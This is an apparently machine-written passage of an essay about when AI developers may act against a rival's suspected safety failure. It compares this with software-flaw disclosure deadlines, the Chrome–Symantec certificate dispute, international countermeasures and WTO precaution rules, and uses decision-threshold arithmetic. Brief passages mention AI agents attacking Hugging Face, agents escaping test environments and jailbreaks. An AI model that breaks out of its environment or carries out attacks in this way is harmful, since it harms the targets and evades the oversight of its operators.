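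Outsiders disagreed about who was right. The security researcher Robert Graham sided with Google and said Microsoft had once forced a similar policy on the industry. Virus Bulletin (2015), a security publication, expressed discomfort with Google "unilaterally deciding what's best for the Internet".

In February 2015, Google kept its firm deadline but added a 14-day grace period for any vendor that committed, before the deadline, to a specific release date within those two weeks (Google, 2015). It also stopped publishing on weekends and US public holidays. The disputed deadline that had made the policy look unreasonable had fallen on a Sunday, so the weekend rule would have delayed publication by a day and the grace period would have delayed it until the fix. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, credited the grace period to discussions with vendors.

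### The current policy and its results

Willis (2021) announced that if a vendor fixes a flaw in time, Google Project Zero will wait another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the update. Its *90+30 policy* sets out the resulting timetable.

| Type of flaw | Time to fix | Possible grace period | Details public if fixed in time | Details public if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
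| Ordinary | 90 days | 14 days | 30 days after the fix | Day 90 |
| Already under attack | 7 days | 3 days | 30 days after the fix | Day 7 |

If the vendor uses the grace period, the details come out on day 120 for an ordinary flaw and day 37 for one under attack.

The other change began as a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but withhold technical details to avoid helping attackers (Willis, 2025). This early notice lets companies that build on the vendor's software prepare for a fix. An AI developer could similarly announce that it had reported a serious jailbreak to a rival without publishing the prompts.

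By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began in February 2015, they fixed 96.9% in time, but this includes 238 fixed during the extra two weeks. They fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within the original 90 days. Subtracting the totals since February 2015 from the lifetime totals gives a rate of about 83% for earlier reports. Most of the improvement in the overall rate therefore came from the grace period rather than from more vendors finishing within 90 days, though vendors that knew they could have another two weeks had less reason to hurry.

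The comparison with the earlier delays of six months or more is better evidence for the deadline. Google also says one vendor began responding 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, and it doesn't name the vendors.

Project Zero maintains that publishing an unfixed flaw has no significant short-term effect on what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one part of a complete attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. Betz's claim that publication invites attacks covered flaws from all sources, including flaws that were easier to exploit, so both claims could be right. Neither company published data that would let an outsider check its claim.

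Google has extended the deadline in only ten of roughly 2,100 cases. In one of them, it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, serious flaws in processor design. Four of the ten involved flaws already under attack, which suggests that the seven-day deadline is harder to apply consistently.

When a vendor denies that a reported flaw is real or refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Google's success rate excludes these disputes because it counts only reports marked new or fixed. The team says serious disagreements about severity are rare.

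Google also applies the deadline to its own products, not only to competitors'. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six unfixed flaws past their deadline, and five were in Google's Android or Pixel products. Project Zero had reported two of them on 17 March, more than seven months earlier. It also normally doesn't give the rest of Google early access to its reports on other vendors' software.

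### Chrome and Symantec's certificates

A web certificate is a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. If one of them gives a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site and read what visitors send to it (Boing Boing, 2017). In 2017, Symantec was one of the largest authorities.

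Google had caught Symantec making mistakes before. In 2015, Symantec admitted to issuing 23 test certificates for the sites of Google and other organisations without their knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more in a few minutes using public certificate logs. Google gave its findings to the other organisations that maintain lists of trusted certificate authorities, for them to check independently.

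On 19 January 2017, a message on a public Mozilla mailing list revealed more suspicious certificates. Most of the trouble came from outside partners that Symantec had authorised to check applicants, particularly CrossCert, a Korean company. Symantec (2017) told Mozilla in February that CrossCert had broken its procedures and that it was closing the whole partner programme. On 23 March, Google announced that it had lost confidence in Symantec and proposed that Chrome gradually stop trusting the company's certificates. Google said the problem had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000.

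Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and said that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers, according to Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’*. It also complained that Google had singled it out even though every major certificate authority had made such mistakes.

Symantec and Google seem to have been counting different things. Symantec counted certificates that someone had shown to be wrong, while Google apparently counted every certificate from partners whose checks it no longer trusted. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran its own inquiry, described in *CA/Symantec Issues*, and confirmed the 127 cases, along with possible further ones. Another version of that page records that Symantec had promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and, where it found inadequate checks, more than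 20,000 from other partners. Together these are probably Google's 30,000.

Google's number was more useful for deciding whether to trust Symantec, because a browser can't distinguish which of the 30,000 certificates had been properly checked. But by calling them "misissuance", Google suggested 30,000 known errors. Its claim would have been easier to defend if it had given both figures and explained the difference.

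Independent audits had not caught the problem. Symantec said that CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates before June 2012 or after June 2016, while the latest audits covered July 2015 to June 2016. The auditors may have done their job within that period, but browser makers could not use a clean report for that year to judge certificates issued later.

### Google's interest and the public discussion

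Google had a commercial interest too. On 26 January 2017, a week after the first message, *The foundation of a more secure web* (Hurst, 2017) announced that Google would run its own top-level certificate authority. Google already ran a smaller authority for its own products, but it depended on another company's authority, which a participant in the public discussion identified as GeoTrust, a Symantec brand. The final plan exempted a few independently operated and audited authorities that depended on Symantec, and another participant assumed that Google's was among them. The exemption had a good technical reason, because those authorities did not rely on Symantec's checks, but it may have spared Google some of the disruption that other customers faced.

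Google reduced the suspicion by making its proposal in public, which it admitted Chrome did not normally do for decisions about certificate authorities. Some of the replies were hostile. One website owner said Google was hurting thousands of innocent site operators to punish Symantec and should make the company redo its checks instead. Others found the timetable confusing. When someone suggested starting with warnings, Ryan Sleevi of Google replied that browsers would meanwhile keep sending private information over connections that might not be safe.

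In March, Google proposed lowering the maximum age of Symantec certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine, with a pause over the winter holidays. Blocking them suddenly would have broken many sites, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. Google also feared that people who saw constant security errors would learn to ignore them.

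Mozilla held its own inquiry rather than simply following Google. In April, Markham (2017), writing for Mozilla, chose to wait for Symantec's own repair plan because Mozilla had given WoSign, another certificate authority, the same chance. In May, the same official, signing as Gerv (2017), invited comments on extra demands and asked people to explain why these were "necessary and proportionate". Mozilla also removed at least one allegation, about an insecure system for issuing certificates, from its published list. The inquiry was the closest thing to an independent review, though Mozilla also had to decide what its own browser would trust.

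In July, Google published its final proposal, which set a later start date than Google's or Mozilla's earlier plans. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and nearly all the rest that October. But the final plan was harsher for Symantec because it ended trust in the company's old system altogether, while the March proposal would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates that lasted nine months. Symantec had to hand over issuing certificates to an independent operator, and it chose another authority, DigiCert. It then decided to sell DigiCert the whole certificate business instead of rebuilding it.

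Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Google carried out the withdrawal over several versions of its browser. No court or regulator ruled on whether Google was right. The best evidence that Google was right is that other browser makers examined the same record and agreed on a gradual withdrawal, and that Symantec had admitted serious failures in its partner programme.

### Retaliation between states

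States face a similar problem when one believes another has broken a treaty and no court can act yet. A countermeasure is a step that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty right, but international law excuses it because it responds to the other state's breach.

The arbitral award of 9 December 1978 in the Air Services dispute between the United States and France is the classic treatment of countermeasures taken before a tribunal can act. The American airline Pan Am wanted to fly from the US West Coast to Paris and switch passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France believed a 1946 agreement didn't allow the switch. On 3 May 1978, French police surrounded a Pan Am aircraft in Paris and stopped the passengers from getting off. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. It also prepared to bar Air France's three weekly flights from Paris to Los Angeles via Montreal.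 The ban was to start on 12 July and last as long as France kept Pan Am out. On 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate, and the ban never took effect.

The tribunal decided that Pan Am had been entitled to make the switch and the United States to order the ban. It held that a state does not always have to wait while negotiations continue. However, it required the response to be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach, taking into account the legal principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. The American order was not clearly excessive by that test. The tribunal also held that once judges can act and order temporary protection, a state may no longer start countermeasures for the same purpose.

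The threat of the ban may have helped produce the agreement. OpenAI's notice to Cursor similarly ended with a deal and no cut-off, although OpenAI and SpaceX never went to arbitration.

In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out general rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Articles 49 to 53 deal with countermeasures:

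- **Purpose and reversibility (article 49).** A state may act only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to get it to comply. As far as possible, it must choose a step that lets both sides resume their obligations later.
- **Limits (article 50).** It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore an agreed procedure for settling the dispute.
- **Proportion (article 51).** The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake.
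- **Notice and suspension (article 52).** The state must first ask the other to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to preserve its rights. It must suspend the countermeasure if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can issue binding decisions, unless the other state obstructs the process.
- **End (article 53).** It must stop once the other state has met its obligations.

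In its commentary, the Commission added that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If there was no breach, the state is responsible for its own illegal act, even if it made an honest mistake. This gives a state a reason to check its evidence carefully before acting.

### Provisional measures on food, animals and plants

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country that restricts imports on these grounds must normally have adequate scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to act provisionally on the information available, but it must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

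The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, enforced the duty to keep seeking evidence in its 1999 report on Japanese fruit rules. Japan required exporters to test their treatment against codling moth, an insect pest, on each variety of fruit. It defended the rule partly as a provisional measure. The Appellate Body agreed with the United States that Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. Nearly four years had passed since the agreement took effect. The Appellate Body declined to set a general time limit because some evidence is harder to gather.

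The Appellate Body also rejected Japan's use of article 5.7 in a 2003 report on American apples, for a different reason. Scientists had long studied fire blight, the plant disease at issue, and had plenty of reliable evidence about whether apples spread it. The Appellate Body ruled that article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is too limited for a proper assessment of the risk, not whenever some uncertainty remains. A country could not call its measure provisional simply because it disliked what most of the studies had found.

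### The conditions they share

None of these examples requires certainty before anyone acts. They share most of the following conditions, in different forms.

| Condition | Project Zero | Chrome and Symantec | Countermeasures | Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim that others can check | Technical report to the vendor | Public logs and Symantec's answers | A particular broken obligation | Available relevant information |
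| Notice first | 90 days, or seven if attacks have begun | Public proposal and months to prepare | Demand, notice and offer to talk, with an exception for urgency | WTO rules on advance notice, with an exception for urgency |
| Proportion | Same timetable for ordinary flaws, whoever made them | Gradual steps | Commensurate with the injury | No more trade restriction than necessary |
| A way back | Little after publication | New certificates from a trusted operator | Reversible as far as possible | Changes after review |
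| An end or review | Fix or fixed date | New system run by someone else | Compliance or, usually, a binding court process | Review within a reasonable time |

Reversibility is the least common of these conditions. Project Zero can't take back a flaw it has published, and Symantec did not get its business back. In both cases the protection came from the notice period, when the accused company could correct a mistake or prepare a fix. An AI developer therefore needs to give more notice before a step it can't undo than before one it can reverse the next day. By that standard, the few days' notice Amazon gave Anthropic about Fable 5 was short, because Amazon could not take back its report to the government.

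Giving notice also helps the accuser. Symantec's answers showed that the problem was bigger than the first message had indicated, and Microsoft told Google exactly when a fix was coming. Google used Symantec's answers to strengthen its case but ignored what Microsoft told it, which is why its decision on Symantec looks better than its decision on Windows.

The accuser should also accept the same treatment, a condition missing from the table. Project Zero meets this condition most clearly. WTO rules forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries, and a state that uses countermeasures may face a claim if it was wrong. Google was in a weaker position on Symantec because Google was becoming a top-level certificate authority itself while deciding which others to trust. An AI developer could come closer to Project Zero's standard by publishing its rules before it has a particular rival in mind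 and applying them to its own models.

### Where the comparison fails

Software vendors can usually run Project Zero's code and see the flaw, and they seldom disagree much about how serious it is, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was almost entirely about seriousness. A vendor can also often repair a flaw completely, but an AI developer may block one jailbreak while similar wording still works, so its rival could dispute whether the problem has been fixed at all. A 90-day deadline would work better for an easily defined failure, such as an agent escaping a test environment through a known hole, than for a claim that a model is generally too willing to help with cyberattacks.

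Project Zero has also sent thousands of reports, so vendors know what will happen when the deadline passes, and outsiders can check whether Google treats companies differently. AI developers rarely formally accuse one another, so each can adjust its notice period to suit the rival and the circumstances.

Google judged Symantec against existing, detailed industry rules, and public logs helped others check the certificates. AI developers have no comparable set of binding safety rules, and most of the evidence about a model's misuse is in its developer's private records. Google could also act by changing its own browser, but few labs have that kind of control over a rival's product. A cloud provider or model supplier may have some, but other labs would need a government to stop the model, and officials might not follow the gradual timetable the accuser had in mind.

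The law of countermeasures fits AI labs even less well. It assumes that one state has broken a duty it owes another, whereas a lab with weak safeguards mostly endangers the public and may owe its competitors nothing. The International Law Commission left open whether a state not directly injured by a breach may take countermeasures for the general good, and a lab acting for public safety would be in that position. Companies are also subject to courts and legislatures, and a rival's carelessness does not entitle a lab to break a contract or a law. Most responses open to labs, such as publishing a finding or refusing a new sale, are legal anyway, so labs would adopt the Commission's conditions voluntarily.

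The closest parallel to Article 5.7 is a developer changing its own conduct. A country uses the article to protect its own territory, much as Alibaba barred its own staff from using Claude Code. The article is therefore a poor basis for demanding that a rival withdraw a model everywhere. It also requires the country to seek more evidence, a duty that would suit a lab that stops using a competitor's tool on suspicion.

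Air Services and the Commission's articles also depend on a tribunal that can take over the dispute. Without one, a lab's interim measure can last indefinitely because nobody else has the authority to end it. The lab could set a date to review the measure, but it would still be judging its own accusation.

AI systems can also do harm faster than these procedures allow for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, so even Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws under attack would have expired after the break-in ended. The exception for urgent countermeasures suits that situation better. It lets a state act at once to preserve its rights, but the response must still be proportionate and the duty to stop still applies. How much evidence a lab should need before acting that quickly depends on the likely harm from acting on a mistaken suspicion and from failing to act on a correct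 one.

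## When acting before review is justified

When a lab suspects a safety failure at a rival, a missed failure and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, and people disagree about which to worry about more. To do even a short calculation, they have to state how likely they think the failure is and how much harm would come from waiting or from a false alarm, though the result can't settle their disagreement.

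### How sure a lab needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the suspected failure is real and serious enough to deserve the response. *H* is the harm that the lab averts by acting now instead of waiting for the review, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. If the lab acts, it averts *H* with probability *p* and causes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting is better than waiting when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

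Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the lab should act if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the doctors' threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and harm is what it does to a healthy one. This is the same formula, with *H* as the benefit and *C* as the harm.

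The numbers in this example are invented. A real failure could cause a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units, and the chance of that loss is 0.5% in each week that the failure continues. Over a six-week review the chance is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 2.96%, so *H* is about 29.6. If a false alarm causes a loss of 20, the threshold is 20/(20 + 29.6), or about 40%. The table covers three other situations.

| Situation | *H* | *C* | Act if *p* is above |
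|---|---|---|---|
| Costly step, six-week review | 29.6 | 20 | 40% |
| Costly step, one-week review | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Costly step, no review for a year | 229 | 20 | 8% |
| Reversible step, six-week review | 29.6 | 2 | 6% |

If review takes one week, the lab should wait unless it is nearly certain that its suspicion is correct. A fairly weak suspicion is enough to justify a step that would cause a loss of only 2 if the suspicion is wrong.

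The formula counts *C* only when the alarm is false. This assumes that if the failure is real, the lab would have had to respond after the review anyway. Otherwise, the extra cost must be subtracted from *H*. The formula also assumes that the reviewer gets the right answer and that the step prevents the whole loss. A lab's response to a rival rarely prevents the whole loss, because the rival still controls its own model. If the step prevents only half the loss, the first threshold rises from 40% to about 57%.

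The 80% figure also assumes that a false alarm does 20 units of damage however short it is. That makes sense if the damage happens at once, for example when customers leave after a public accusation. If the damage builds up evenly over six weeks, a one-week false alarm does only about 3.3 units, and the threshold stays at 40%. The prospect of a quick review is therefore a strong reason to wait mainly when the response does most of its damage at the start.

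Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting, which happens when doctors use the same event both to define a disease and to measure its harm. A lab would make this mistake if it called a jailbreak real only when it led to a disaster, and then multiplied the probability *p* that the jailbreak is real by the weekly risk of a disaster. To avoid this, *p* should depend on the flaw itself, such as whether it gives attackers substantial new help, and the weekly risk should cover what attackers then do with it.

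That weekly risk is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the first threshold would be about 87%, and at 5% it would be about 7%. Two honest experts could easily differ that much about a new model, so they could agree that a flaw was probably real and still disagree about whether to act.

An accuser may also give too little weight to the harm from a false alarm, because most of it falls on the accused lab and its users. If the accuser counts only a fifth of the total harm, its threshold for acting drops from 40% to about 12%, and it will act on suspicions that a neutral judge would leave to the review.

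### The weight of an accusation

Suppose an informed outsider gives a suspected failure a 10% chance of being real before anyone speaks up, and a rival makes an accusation in 80% of the cases where the failure is real and 40% of the cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 suspected failures, 100 are real, and the rival makes accusations about 80 of them. It also makes accusations about 360 of the 900 that aren't real. An accusation therefore has an 80/440, or about 18%, chance of being correct.

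A reviewer might catch 80% of real failures, as the rival does, but raise a false alarm in only 5% of the other cases. The reviewer would then report 80 real failures and 45 false ones, so a report would have a 64% chance (80/125) of being correct. The reviewer's reports would be more reliable than the rival's only because the reviewer raises fewer false alarms about safe models.

In the example above, an accusation at 18% would justify the reversible step but not the costly one. The reviewer's report would justify both.

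A rival can often raise false alarms without lying. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the labs' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but adds that the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A lab that sincerely believes in its own caution may easily believe the worst about a competitor.

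The accuser's interests can also make a warning more credible. Amazon would have lost money from a long shutdown of Claude Fable 5, so it had less reason to exaggerate than a pure competitor. If such an accuser speaks up in only 20% of cases where the suspected failure isn't real, the chance that its warning is right rises to about 31%.

Accusations from several rivals are stronger evidence than one accusation only if each rival has investigated independently. If each would make an accusation 80% of the time when a failure is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, three independent accusations would raise the probability of a failure from 10% to about 47%. If two of the rivals were only repeating the first one's claim, the probability would rise to just 18%, the same as with one accuser. It would help more if the accuser shared a test that others could run.

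### Acting early against permanent harm

The main argument for acting early is that some harm is irreversible. Governments adopted a well-known version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a narrower version for irreversible harm, and in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) he describes the attitude behind it as "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

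The judge Richard Posner argues for acting early on climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so they build up while a government waits for better evidence. Posner treats modest emissions cuts now as the price of an option, because they make it less expensive to slow the warming later if it turns out to be dangerous.

Among AI developers, this argument is strongest when a rival is about to release a dangerous model for anyone to download, because no one could recall the copies after a later review. If the release alone created a 10% chance of the loss of 1,000, *H* would be 100 and the threshold for the costly step would be about 17%. A faster review would raise that threshold only if the reviewer finished before the release.

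Precautions can also do permanent harm. Sunstein gives the example of a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels. It may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks of their own, and it can't recover the money it spends on equipment. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Sunstein argues that anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

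A shutdown could also leave a hospital's security staff without the model they use to find flaws, and an attacker could get in during the weeks it was offline. If a false alarm carried even a 1% risk of a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would rise from 20 to 30, and the threshold for acting would rise from 40% to about 50%. People who argue for early action often count this sort of harm only when it results from waiting.

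Sunstein still supports precaution in some cases. He thinks the likely permanent damage from climate change justifies permanent spending to limit it. He also points out that a harm must be serious as well as irreversible, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for a special precautionary principle. The exposure of a few test files is therefore a poor reason for a lab to take drastic action, even though nobody can make the files secret again.

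His second idea of irreversibility fits the formula less well. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that they have lost something unique, and he thinks measuring that loss on the same scale as money distorts their view. Deaths from an AI-assisted attack are also hard to compare with a start-up's lost revenue. A lab can still use the formula, but it should say how it weighed deaths against money, because that choice may matter more than anything it knows about the model.

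### Waiting for the review

Economists have used irreversibility to argue for patience too. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a virgin redwood forest that its owners could preserve or log. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but they can't undo logging. When better information is on the way, they should therefore require more than a small expected profit before logging, because logging also gives up the chance to use that information. Economists call this benefit of waiting the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

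For a lab, a public accusation or a report to a government is hard to reverse, like logging the forest. We can use the numbers above to estimate the value of waiting over a year when a suspicion has a 20% chance of being right. Acting at once averts an expected loss of about 46 but adds an expected loss of 16 from a possible false alarm, for a net gain of about 30. Waiting six weeks and acting only if the reviewer confirms the failure averts an expected loss of about 40 and never raises a false alarm. Both are better than doing nothing, but waiting is better by about 10.

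A lab that compared acting now only with never acting would use the 8% threshold and go ahead, although it could do better by waiting. This mistake is probably common, because someone who has found a frightening flaw naturally thinks about what happens if nobody ever acts.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) identifies a weakness in Arrow and Fisher's original argument for waiting. They assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not a forest's owners developed it. In a dispute between labs, a review may never start unless somebody hands over evidence or the accused lab opens its records. A lab that waits without asking anyone to investigate gives up the benefit of acting and gets no information in return.

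If no review comes for a year, the threshold for the drastic step falls to about 8%. The true figure is probably higher, because a false alarm that lasts a year would do more harm than the figure of 20 assumes, but a long wait still lowers the threshold. Anyone who tells a lab to wait should be able to name the reviewer and a likely date for the review.

Acting before a review can also make the review harder, as when OpenAI blocked access to the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Blocking such a model is sensible, but the developer should keep a secure copy of the model, along with its records, for reviewers to examine.

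### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each lab judges carefully, a group of labs can act too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) found that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

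"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it is too dangerous, but one disagrees and cools the planet anyway. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

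If each of *N* judges has a probability *f* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*

Suppose six labs each examine a rival's safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to accuse the rival publicly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. No lab in this example is selfish or biased, and the risk exceeds 5% only because several labs can each act alone. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, each person is wrong about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance of a mistaken action reaches about 50%.

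The 26% figure assumes the labs make mistakes independently. If all six read the same report and would misread it in the same way, the chance of a false accusation is only 5%. But if one lab makes a false accusation, all six do, and outsiders may take their agreement as strong confirmation even though it is no better evidence than a single accusation.

Labs do much better if each gathers its own evidence and they then judge it together. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, and they act only on the average of their estimates, the chance of a false alarm falls from 5% to about 0.003%. Real labs would improve much less, because they use similar tests and share many assumptions. Pooling evidence can still correct mistakes that would spread if the labs all relied on one report.

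Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act alone less readily. Sharing data and reasoning is the most direct of the several ways they offer to follow it, but they admit that this may be impossible when the information is itself dangerous. One example is a working jailbreak, although labs could share results and severity estimates without the prompts.

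When people can't talk to one another, each can correct for the curse privately. A lab would ask how good its planned accusation would look if every other lab had seen similar evidence and decided against making it. In the paper's example, each person in a group of two should act only if the step looks better than neutral by about 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. A lab could apply this roughly by requiring more evidence before it makes an accusation when it knows that several competitors have tested the same model and said nothing.

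People can also keep their opinions but let someone else decide. They might defer to a law or an institution, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would support them. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They observed the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

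A majority vote among six labs would almost eliminate mistaken accusations in the example above, since the chance that at least four would be wrong independently is below 0.01%. But it could also block correct ones. If a flaw is hard to see and each lab would recognise it only 40% of the time, at least one lab would recognise it in about 95% of cases, but a majority would do so in only about 18%.

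Whistleblowers complicate the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with his security clearance would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* extends this objection by citing their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. The right voters might also include people who couldn't have leaked the papers but would have benefited from the leak. And if other pressures already keep people too quiet, the unilateralist's curse, though still a bias, may bring them closer to the right amount of action.

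That last reply is useful for AI developers because the pressures on them vary with the response. A lab already has good reasons to keep quiet about a rival's jailbreak, since its own model probably has one too, so it needs little extra restraint before sending a private warning. It needs much more before asking for a restriction on the rival's model, because it may profit from one. The curse also hardly applies to a private warning, because a mistaken one does little damage even if all six labs send it.

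Requiring every lab's consent would let a single lab block a justified response. Bostrom and colleagues describe cases in which one member can spoil a joint effort, such as by using a veto in the UN Security Council. If six labs had to agree before responding to a real failure and each had an independent 20% chance of missing it, at least one would withhold consent about 74% of the time. Requiring a majority is safer than requiring unanimity or letting one lab act alone, provided that the accused lab doesn't get a vote and its competitors have to show their evidence.

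### Reversible steps in the meantime

A lab can take partial action before review. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) quotes a general rule that Anthony Fisher developed from his work with Arrow. Under this rule, reversible choices should get extra weight when costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. The paper describes this as giving something up to preserve the status quo while people gather information.

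In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without another test above the higher one, and test first in between. A lab that moderately suspects a rival of a safety failure can also test first, for example by trying a suspected jailbreak on several companies' models before accusing one of them.

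With a cost of 2 and a six-week review, the threshold for a reversible step is only about 6%, so most steps taken near that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a lab responds to ten suspicions that each have a 10% chance of being right, it will waste about nine responses at a total cost of 18, but it will avert an expected loss of 29.6 in the one real case. The policy is still worthwhile, though staff will need some patience with frequent false alarms.

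The low threshold also depends on the easily reversed step working. If that step prevents half the loss, the threshold rises to about 12%. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold rises to about 40%, the same as for the step that is harder to reverse. This is a serious limitation, because the steps a lab can most easily reverse are mostly changes to its own systems. A lab can protect itself from a rival's faulty tool by not using it, but this doesn't protect the rival's other customers.

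Some steps, such as cutting off a customer, become harder to reverse over time. A lab can limit this by setting a date on which the step ends unless someone renews it. Each renewal should require new evidence, because a suspicion still unconfirmed after several months of investigation is probably weaker than it was at the start.

Reversible steps suit the more common case, in which the evidence is incomplete and a review could realistically finish before the harm occurs. The remaining objection is that they may be a way to avoid a difficult decision. If a rival's agents are already attacking hospitals, a lab that only tightens its own tests has not responded to the danger. *H* is then very large even over a few hours, and the formula supports the more drastic step.

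### Handing the evidence to an authority

A lab can also leave the decision to a public body, which follows from Bostrom and colleagues' advice to defer to existing institutions. One body with a 5% false alarm rate makes fewer mistaken interventions than six labs with the same rate that can each act alone. A public body may also be able to demand records that a rival would never see, and it does not gain customers if the accused lab has to stop.

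*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and others who know about an incident, which could include rivals. But such a system hardly exists for AI in the United States. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no general US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it has caused concrete harm.

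In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a way for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It is unclear whether a lab will be able to use it to report a rival.

The main objection is that handing over evidence can itself lead to a shutdown. Fable 5 was offline within about a day of Amazon's report on it. If officials are likely to order a shutdown as soon as they receive a report, the lab should judge its report by the 40% threshold for a drastic step, not the 6% threshold for a minor one, even though officials would give the order.

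This problem has a partial solution. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns that mechanisms that confuse the three will serve none of their purposes. A lab could give its evidence to technical staff who test models, state how confident it is, and ask for a test instead of a restriction. Officials could still ignore the request, but they would find it harder to claim that the evidence had settled the matter.

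The authority may also be biased or lack the skill to judge the claim. Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones. They also note that when a problem crosses borders, obeying national laws only shifts the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, because the country that most favours a step is the most likely to allow it. A shutdown order from one government can cut off users everywhere, as the order on Fable 5 did.

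These are good reasons to choose the authority carefully, but they don't justify silence about an urgent danger. If a lab believes that a rival's model could help someone kill thousands of people, it should tell the people who can prevent that, even if they may overreact. For less urgent claims, the lab should contact the rival first and give it enough time to answer.

### What punishment does to disclosure

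All of this assumes someone has noticed a failure, and often only the developer can. If rivals, customers and officials punish a developer for what it discloses, the next developer may keep quiet. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying out safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal because developers are reluctant to reveal things that could increase their legal liability.

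The incentive is easy to write down. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing an incident, *K* the cost if outsiders later discover that the company hid it, and *q* the chance that they do. A company that cares only about its own costs will disclose if

*D* < *qK*

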